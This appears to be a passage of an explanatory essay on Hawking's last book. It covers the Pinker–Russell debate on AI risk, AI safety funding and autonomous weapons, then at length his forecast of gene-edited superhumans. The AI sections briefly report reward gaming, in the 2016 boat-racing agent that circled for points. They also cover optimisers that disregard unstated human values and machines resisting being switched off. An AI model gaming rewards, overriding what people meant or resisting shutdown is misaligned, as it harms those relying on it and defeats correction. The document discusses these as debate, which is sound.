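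The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker made the fullest case against both fears in *We're told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018), which names Hawking. He argues that a machine would not want power just because it was intelligent, since intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal and does not supply the goal. In his view, people combine intelligence with a desire to dominate because they evolved in competition, but engineers need not build machines that way. Hawking had said much the same to the biologist on Reddit.

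Pinker also discusses a version of the anthill story in which an AI that controls the water level behind a dam drowns a town. He thinks the story is self-refuting because it requires designers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and an AI clever enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what people meant. He writes that the ability to balance conflicting goals "is intelligence", not an extra that engineers might forget to install.

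Pinker and Russell debated this in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). Pinker pointed out that ordinary machines already serve several goals, since even a car has brakes and a catalytic converter. Russell replied that a thousand goals still add up to a single ranking of possible futures, and that any list of goals will leave things out. Nobody would think to include the colour of the sky, but many people would be upset if a machine changed it. Worse, a powerful optimiser tends to push whatever the list omits to an extreme.

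For example, suppose an AI decides how many hectares, *x*, to flood for a dam, up to a limit of 100. Its goal counts only electricity, worth 10*x*, so it floods all 100. But people also care about what lives on the land, and suppose that this loss is 0.1*x*². The true value of the project is then 10*x* − 0.1*x*², which peaks at 250 when 50 hectares are flooded and falls to zero at 100. The dam has no net benefit because the designers left the loss out of the AI's goal.

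Pinker claims that a superintelligence would understand what people meant, but he also insists that intelligence and goals are separate, so an AI could know that people wanted the town to stay dry and flood it anyway. Russell makes the same point in reply to Brooks, who thought that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell says that it might understand them, but they would be "none of its concern".

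Pinker's point about testing is stronger. In 2016 OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points instead of for finishing. The boat went round in circles hitting the same targets, caught fire and never completed the course, but scored higher than human players. Competent engineers had made the mistake that Pinker considers too stupid to worry about, but they noticed it at once and it did no harm. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker adds that prophets of doom neglect the norms and institutions that keep technology under control. Russell answers that a safety culture consists of people pointing out what could go wrong, and that advanced societies still had the Chernobyl and Fukushima disasters.

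Pinker also rejected Omohundro's argument, on the grounds that his iPhone does not resist when he drops it in the toilet and that a bee dies when it stings. Neither example counts against the argument, which was about machines that plan ahead. A phone does not plan, and the bee's death protects its colony.

Finally, Pinker distrusted calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous harm, since they could justify precautions against "toxic killer gerbils". This is a fair objection to anyone who relies on the size of *G* − *B* alone, as Hawking nearly does. Russell replied that if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding such gerbils, someone ought to ask whether it was a good idea.

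### Jobs

Several critics thought unemployment was the more urgent problem. Ng expected robots to take people's jobs. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and computer scientist who spoke after Hawking in Beijing in April 2017, asked what people would do in ten to fifteen years if AI took half of all jobs, according to CGTN's *Will AI really lead to human extinction, as Hawking suggested at GMIC?* (2017). Pinker expected the change to be slow, because unloading a dishwasher is a harder engineering problem than driving a car.

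Hawking's Reddit answer is more useful than the book's line about "prosperity and equality" because it gives a condition. If machines produce everything, he wrote, people can live in luxury provided they share the wealth, but most will be poor if the machines' owners successfully lobby against sharing it.

Mass unemployment has not happened, but workers' share of US income has fallen since about 2000, which fits Hawking's worry about who receives the gains from technology. That decline began well before modern AI.

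### The press in October 2018

Most newspapers and broadcasters worked from extracts in the Sunday Times and made the chapter sound more alarming than it is. Business Insider India's *Stephen Hawking feared intelligent machines could destroy humans* (2018) based its headline on Hawking's sentence that one can imagine AI "potentially subduing us" with weapons "we cannot even understand". The Houston television station KHOU reported that he wanted restrictions on how quickly AI grows, but in the chapter he asks for research, not restrictions. The science writer Michael Brooks instead found the remarks on AI "curiously prosaic", in a review quoted in Mind Matters' *Stephen Hawking and the AI Apocalypse* (2018).

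Cheryl Chumley's column in The Washington Times (2018) joined Hawking's phrase "will of its own" to his line about competence with only an ellipsis between them. But she understood the anthill argument, and imagined a home-security AI that keeps a family safe by never letting them out. She also caught Hawking's mistake in naming Bill Gates and Steve Wozniak as sharing his concerns. Gates had said in 2017 that "we shouldn't panic" about AI, and Wozniak had said in January 2018 that it did not scare him at all. The chapter's only forecast for a particular year was that there would be about thirty mega-cities of over ten million people by 2025. This was close to the UN's count of 33 for that year, but the UN had already counted 33 in 2018.

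### What Hawking asked for and what followed

Hawking wanted research on control to begin long before "the night before the first strong AI is switched on". The January 2015 open letter asked for the same thing in general terms: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It did not ask anyone to stop or slow AI development. An attached document divided the work into four problems: verification (whether engineers built a system correctly), validity (whether they built the right system), security (how to keep attackers out), and control (whether people can still correct a system after building it wrongly).

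In 2014 Hawking and his co-authors wrote in The Independent that serious work on these questions was being done at non-profit institutes, and they named only four. Musk then gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million, and in July 2015 the institute announced grants to 37 research teams. In "AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025", Stephen McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, many times more than in 2014 but still very few compared with the number making AI more capable. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, but both countries dropped the word "safety" from the names in 2025.

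Hawking's other request was to stop the race in autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets by themselves. Blum reports in *The People Calling Elon Musk a Luddite Are Trolling the Future* that about 1,000 AI researchers signed an open letter in July 2015 calling for a ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no rare materials, so the signatories expected them to become cheap and to reach terrorists through the black market. In the book, Hawking also cites the 2010 Flash Crash, when automated trading sent share prices plunging within minutes, and asks what a similar accident would look like between armies.

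Diplomats have moved slowly on autonomous weapons. In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a binding treaty by 2026, and in December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks. The main negotiations are in Geneva, where a group of government experts had until a review conference in November 2026 to propose the elements of an agreement. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a ban. No binding treaty was in force when the conference was due to open.

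## The forecast of gene-edited superhumans

Partway through Chapter 3, which is about alien life, Hawking turns to the future of human life. For three and a half billion years, he writes, living things changed through random mutation and natural selection. Over the past 10,000 years, people have also passed on information outside their genes, mostly in writing. Hawking estimates that human evolution has changed our DNA by about one bit (the answer to one yes/no question) a year, while new books in English add about a hundred billion bits a year, most of it "garbage". Human instincts have not kept up. Aggression used to help people survive, but with nuclear weapons it could kill everyone.

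Hawking thinks there is no time to wait for natural selection to make people cleverer and kinder, so he expects them to do it themselves, in a phase he calls "self-designed evolution". People will begin by repairing single-gene defects, such as those that cause cystic fibrosis and muscular dystrophy. Intelligence will be harder to change because many genes affect it, but he is "sure" that people will discover how to modify both intelligence and aggression this century. Governments will probably ban genetic engineering of humans, and some people will break the bans to get better memories, resistance to disease or longer lives. Unimproved humans will be unable to compete with these superhumans and will "die out, or become unimportant".

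Hawking's forecast of gene-edited superhumans requires heritable genome editing, which means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that descendants inherit the change. Intelligence is polygenic, meaning that many genes each have a small effect on it.

Hawking does not name a gene-editing method here. The best known is CRISPR, which biologists adapted in 2012 from a defence bacteria use against viruses. A strand of RNA guides an enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA, which the enzyme cuts. The cell then repairs the cut, often with small errors that disable the gene. Center for Health Journalism's *Q&A* (2019) compares CRISPR to a computer's find-and-replace tool.

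### The 1996 lecture

Hawking wrote this forecast long before CRISPR existed. The passage comes almost word for word from his lecture *Life in the Universe* (1996), which is on his website. The website misdates at least one other speech, but 1996 is about right for this one. The genome project was still under way, and the only planets outside the solar system that the lecture mentions orbit pulsars. Astronomers announced the first planet around an ordinary star in October 1995.

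| 1996 lecture | 2018 book |
|---|---|
| "during the next century" | "during this century" |
| "Laws will be passed" | "Laws will probably be passed" |
| "There is a project now on" to map human DNA | "We have now mapped DNA" |
| "If this race manages to redesign itself" | "If the human race manages to redesign itself" |
| Human genes hold as much information as 50 Mills & Boon romances | Fifty Harry Potter books |

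The deadline is 2100 in both versions, so the change of century does not alter the forecast. The change from "this race" to "the human race" matters more. In the lecture, "this race" is the superhumans, who colonise the stars after everyone else has died out or become unimportant. In the book, humanity as a whole seems to colonise them.

The book also leaves out a paragraph in which Hawking said that machines could redesign themselves too, so the next phase of evolution might be "biological, or mechanical". Without it, readers can easily miss that he saw gene editing and AI as two routes to that phase.

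Hawking returned to the subject several times in between. At the White House in 1998, he said he was predicting human genetic engineering, not recommending it. In Mumbai in January 2001, he listed it among the scientific realities the world would have to confront, according to a Times of India report reproduced in GMWatch's *Hawking wants GM humans*.

### What the newspapers added

The Sunday Times printed an extract two days before the book came out, alongside an article by its science editor. A blog post, Fresh Science Trends' *Stephen Hawking’s last fear was rise of the superhuman* (2018), appears to be a copy of that article. The post calls the forecast Hawking's "final prediction", although the forecast was 22 years old, and says he expected "wealthy people" to edit their own and their children's DNA.

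The passage does not mention the rich. Stanley-Becker (2018), in *Stephen Hawking feared race of ‘superhumans’ able to manipulate their own DNA*, noticed this and traced the claim about the wealthy to the accompanying article, but still wrote near the top of his story that Hawking worried about them. Reisinger (2018), in Fortune's *‘Self-Designed Evolution.’ Stephen Hawking Feared the Rise of Genetically Modified Superhumans*, included "especially the wealthy" in his account of what Hawking believed. Many readers already had this fear. In a July 2018 Pew survey, Americans' biggest worry about CRISPR was that only the wealthy would get it, according to MIT Technology Review's *We won’t use CRISPR to make super-smart babies*.

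Reisinger also wrote that people might be engineered to be "even aggressive", and Live Science made a similar mistake. Hawking presumably meant less aggressive, since he wanted people to become "better natured".

### Genes against computers

In 2001 the German magazine Focus asked Hawking which was more likely to succeed humanity, intelligent robots or a genetically engineered super race. British newspapers presented his reply as a call to action. In The Independent, *Hawking* (Carrell, 2001) reported that he wanted people to be genetically engineered so that computers would not overtake them. In The Observer, *Alter our DNA or robots will take over, warns Hawking* (Paton Walsh, 2001) also reported him as saying that computers double their performance "every month".

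The futurist Ray Kurzweil answered these reports within days. He argued in *Response to Stephen Hawking* (2001) that engineering people "through the birth cycle" would be "absurdly slow", because machines would surpass humans before the first edited children grew up. Even an improved brain would run on nerve cells, and he estimated that electronic circuits were 100 million times faster. He preferred connecting brains to computers, though he thought this would let people keep up with AI only until about mid-century.

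Hawking had made the same objection himself. Kurzweil's website asked him for his original words, and *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* (Angelica, 2001) published them on 14 September. Hawking had said that genetic engineering would be slow, because people would have to wait about 18 years to see the effect of a change, whereas computers doubled their speed and memory every 18 months. He called "direct connections to the brain" urgent. Angelica blamed the misquotation on translation from English to German and back. The distortion was avoidable, since IT World Canada had reported the 18-year wait correctly.

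The comparison is easy to work out:

18 years ÷ 1.5 years = 12 doublings, and 2^12 = 4,096

Computers would therefore become about 4,000 times more powerful while one gene-edited child grew up. Hawking made the same comparison in 2014 in the Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines* and concluded that computers might supersede people.

The argument also undermines the claim in chapter 3 that the superhumans would improve "at an ever-increasing rate". If each round of editing takes 18 years to assess, a century allows only five rounds, and the children of cleverer people would not grow up any faster. Scientists could skip the wait by relying on genetic studies of people already alive, but they would then make each new set of changes without knowing how the last had turned out.

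### How scientists reacted in 2018

Martin Rees, the astronomer royal and an old friend of Hawking's, called changing the genome for enhancement "a remote, risky and dubious project" because most characteristics depend on many genes. He also doubted that people would want it, pointing out that a Californian sperm bank offering sperm from Nobel prizewinners had closed for lack of demand. The closure is weak evidence for this, because the bank produced more than 200 children and closed two years after its founder died. But in a longer statement printed with the same article, Rees thought that human minds and bodies might become "malleable" within a few decades.

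Chris Rapley, a climate scientist at University College London, went much further than Hawking, writing that the demise of unaltered humans would be not only inevitable "but necessary". He hoped that enhanced people would be rational enough to look after the planet.

Matthew Willmann, a plant biologist at Cornell, told Live Science that such predictions were a way to scare people about a useful technology (Letzter, 2018, *Stephen Hawking Said 'Superhumans' Will Replace Us*). He argued that biologists can edit a trait only if they know how its genes work. They learn this in plants by breaking genes and watching what goes wrong, which nobody could do with children. Willmann also thought it would be incredibly difficult to get around the laws without the world noticing. But He Jiankui, a scientist in China, had already edited embryos in secret, and this became public only the next month.

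### Repairing single genes

Hawking was right that repair would come before enhancement. British and American regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell disease, in late 2023. Doctors remove a patient's blood stem cells, edit them in a laboratory and put them back, so the patient's children do not inherit the change. Cystic fibrosis and muscular dystrophy are harder to treat by gene editing because the editing tool has to reach cells inside the lungs or in muscles all over the body. Hawking called such defects "fairly easy to identify and correct", and they have proved fairly easy to identify but not to correct.

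Editing an embryo would avoid the problem, since every later cell descends from the first one. In 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University tried this with base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. News reports on the team's preprint praised its "startling precision", and The Hastings Center's *Off Target* criticized the coverage for making the technology seem safer and more inevitable than it was. Columbia University Irving Medical Center gave a more cautious account of the final version, published in September. According to its *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos*, the editing worked completely in some experiments but sometimes caused unpredictable changes, so doctors cannot yet use it safely.

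Alexis Komor, a pioneer of genome editing, nevertheless called the work a "gateway to embryo editing to do enhancements" (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*). The study's supporters included Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens embryos.

### Editing many genes at once

Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, calculated what might happen if scientists could edit several genes in an embryo at once. They assumed that the DNA variants most strongly linked to common diseases cause the difference in risk. Ten edits would cut the lifetime risk of type 2 diabetes from 10% to 0.2% and that of Alzheimer's disease from 5% to under 0.6%, but would cut the risk of depression only from 15% to 9%. Five edits would lower LDL cholesterol by about five standard deviations, taking it far outside the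 normal range.

These effects are so large partly because some protective variants are rare. If a fraction *p* of the copies of a gene in the population are already the better version, and each copy improves a trait by *a*, then editing an average embryo to have two good copies gains

2 × (1 − *p*) × *a*

When the better version is rare, almost everyone gains nearly 2*a*. But the variants linked to intelligence are mostly common and have tiny effects. If half of all copies are already the better version and each better copy adds 0.3 IQ points, one edit gains 0.3 points on average. Fifty flawless edits would then gain 15 points, enough to move an average person to about the top sixth of the population.

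Visscher and colleagues think scientists might be able to edit tens or hundreds of variants in about 30 years, well within Hawking's deadline. They did not model intelligence, but they could imagine large changes to it. So the number of genes involved is not enough to rule out Hawking's forecast.

A bigger problem is knowing what to edit. Neighbouring stretches of DNA tend to be inherited together, so a variant linked to a trait may only be close to the one that affects it, and editing the wrong one would do nothing. When Visscher and colleagues assumed that the two most important of the ten variants for heart disease were wrong, the reduction in risk fell from 32-fold to less than tenfold. Many variants also affect several traits, so an edit that raised intelligence might increase the risk of a disease. In *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), Shai Carmi,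 Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell called the approach too risky for its uncertain benefits. Three gene-editing scientists quoted by MIT Technology Review in early 2019 thought intelligence was too complex to engineer, and they were glad that it was.

There is less evidence on aggression. In 1993 the geneticist Han Brunner and colleagues traced impulsive violence among the men of one Dutch family to a mutation that disabled a single gene, *MAOA*. Repairing such a mutation might help a few people, but ordinary differences in aggression are polygenic too.

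### Choosing embryos for intelligence

Some parents are already trying to have more intelligent children without gene editing. NPR (2026) visited Herasight, an American company that tests embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) for disease risks and for traits including height and IQ. The laboratory combines the effects of many genetic variants into a polygenic score, and the parents choose which embryo to implant.

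The gain depends on how well the score predicts intelligence. In 2018 James Lee and colleagues, using genetic data from 1.1 million people, produced scores that explained 7–10% of the differences in people's performance on cognitive tests. Let *V* be this share. Genetic differences between siblings are about half as large, measured as variance, as those in the whole population, and the best of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Since one standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, choosing the best of ten embryos gains

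15 × 1.54 × √(*V* ÷ 2)

With *V* at 10%, the gain is about 5 points. The real gain is probably lower, because such scores partly measure the advantages of growing up with educated parents, which siblings share. In 2019 Ehud Karavani, Carmi and colleagues estimated the gain at about 2.5 points. The gain is proportional to the square root of a score's predictive power, so doubling that power raises the gain by only about 40%.

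According to Visscher and colleagues, a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to change a trait by one standard deviation. Embryo screening cannot produce Hawking's superhumans, because it only lets parents choose among children they could have had anyway.

### The laws and the people who break them

Hawking forecast laws against genetically engineering humans, but such laws already existed. Germany banned changes to the human germ line in 1990. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention, which opened for signature in 1997, forbids any intervention intended to change the genome of a person's descendants. Yet 21 years later, the forecast was less certain in the book than in its earlier version, with "will be passed" changed to "will probably be passed". In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited heritable editing and none expressly allowed it.

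The bans have gaps. Only about thirty countries have ratified the Oviedo Convention, and neither Britain nor Germany has signed it. Since late 2015, the United States Congress has stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials, but it does this through a budget clause that has to be renewed every year.

He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, showed that Hawking was also right about people breaking the rules. In November 2018, less than six weeks after the book came out, he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR to make them resistant to HIV. The South China Morning Post's *The future of gene editing* called this a step towards the future Hawking had envisioned. The experiment matched his forecast more closely than most reports noticed, because the twins had no genetic disease to repair and "resistance to disease" was one of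 the improvements Hawking thought people would find irresistible. But He Jiankui did not reproduce the natural mutation he was trying to copy, so nobody knows whether the girls are resistant to HIV.

A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. A third edited child was born from his project, but no one else is known to have produced one since. The bans seem to have held back other scientists so far.

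Some companies want to change the law instead of breaking it. In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced a company called Manhattan Project, which NPR (2025) described as the first to say publicly that it planned to work towards gene-edited babies. Its stated aim was to end genetic disease. Greely, a bioethicist at Stanford, objected in Stein (2025) that when a start-up moves fast and breaks things in reproduction, "the things you are breaking are babies". Cross (2026) reported in *Q&A* that by March 2026 Tie had closed one embryo-editing company and was opening another. Her current company, Origin Genomics, is testing its technology on cells in New York, and *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) describes its case for reconsidering the ban. Origin Genomics also aims to prevent disease, but a presenter on OPB (2026) noted that some people were already talking about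 taller or more intelligent babies.

In May 2025, three international organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. A moratorium would be hard to keep if countries started to compete. Visscher and colleagues cite a survey in which 64% of respondents in India supported editing embryos for intelligence, far more than in any other country surveyed. They suggest that governments might allow enhancement for fear of falling behind. Hawking did not consider this pressure and wrote only about individual temptation.

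### Would unimproved humans die out?

This is the weakest part of the forecast. Hawking says only "presumably" and gives no argument for it. People who lose the competition for jobs or power do not stop having children. Edited people could also have children with anyone else, so they would not be a separate species, and their edited genes would spread through the population.

Gene editing would also probably reach too few people to replace unimproved humans quickly. Heritable editing requires IVF, which accounts for only a few per cent of births even in rich countries. Visscher and colleagues calculate that if 1% of people had their cholesterol lowered by five standard deviations, the population's average would fall by only 0.05 standard deviations. Replacement would take many generations or near-universal editing, and if nearly everyone were edited, there would be few unimproved people to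 replace.

Hawking's alternative, that unedited humans would become unimportant, is easier to believe. Visscher and colleagues found that editing would make health more unequal at first, and that inequality would fall below its starting level only after more than half of the population had edited genomes. They warn that if only richer people could afford editing, diseases such as depression and heart disease might become diseases of the poor. Biopolitical Times' *Briefly Noted* accuses them of playing down the connection with eugenics by defining eugenics as state coercion, when parents' choices in a market could produce similar results. Newspapers wrongly reported that Hawking had warned about the rich, but that would have been a better warning than the one he gave.
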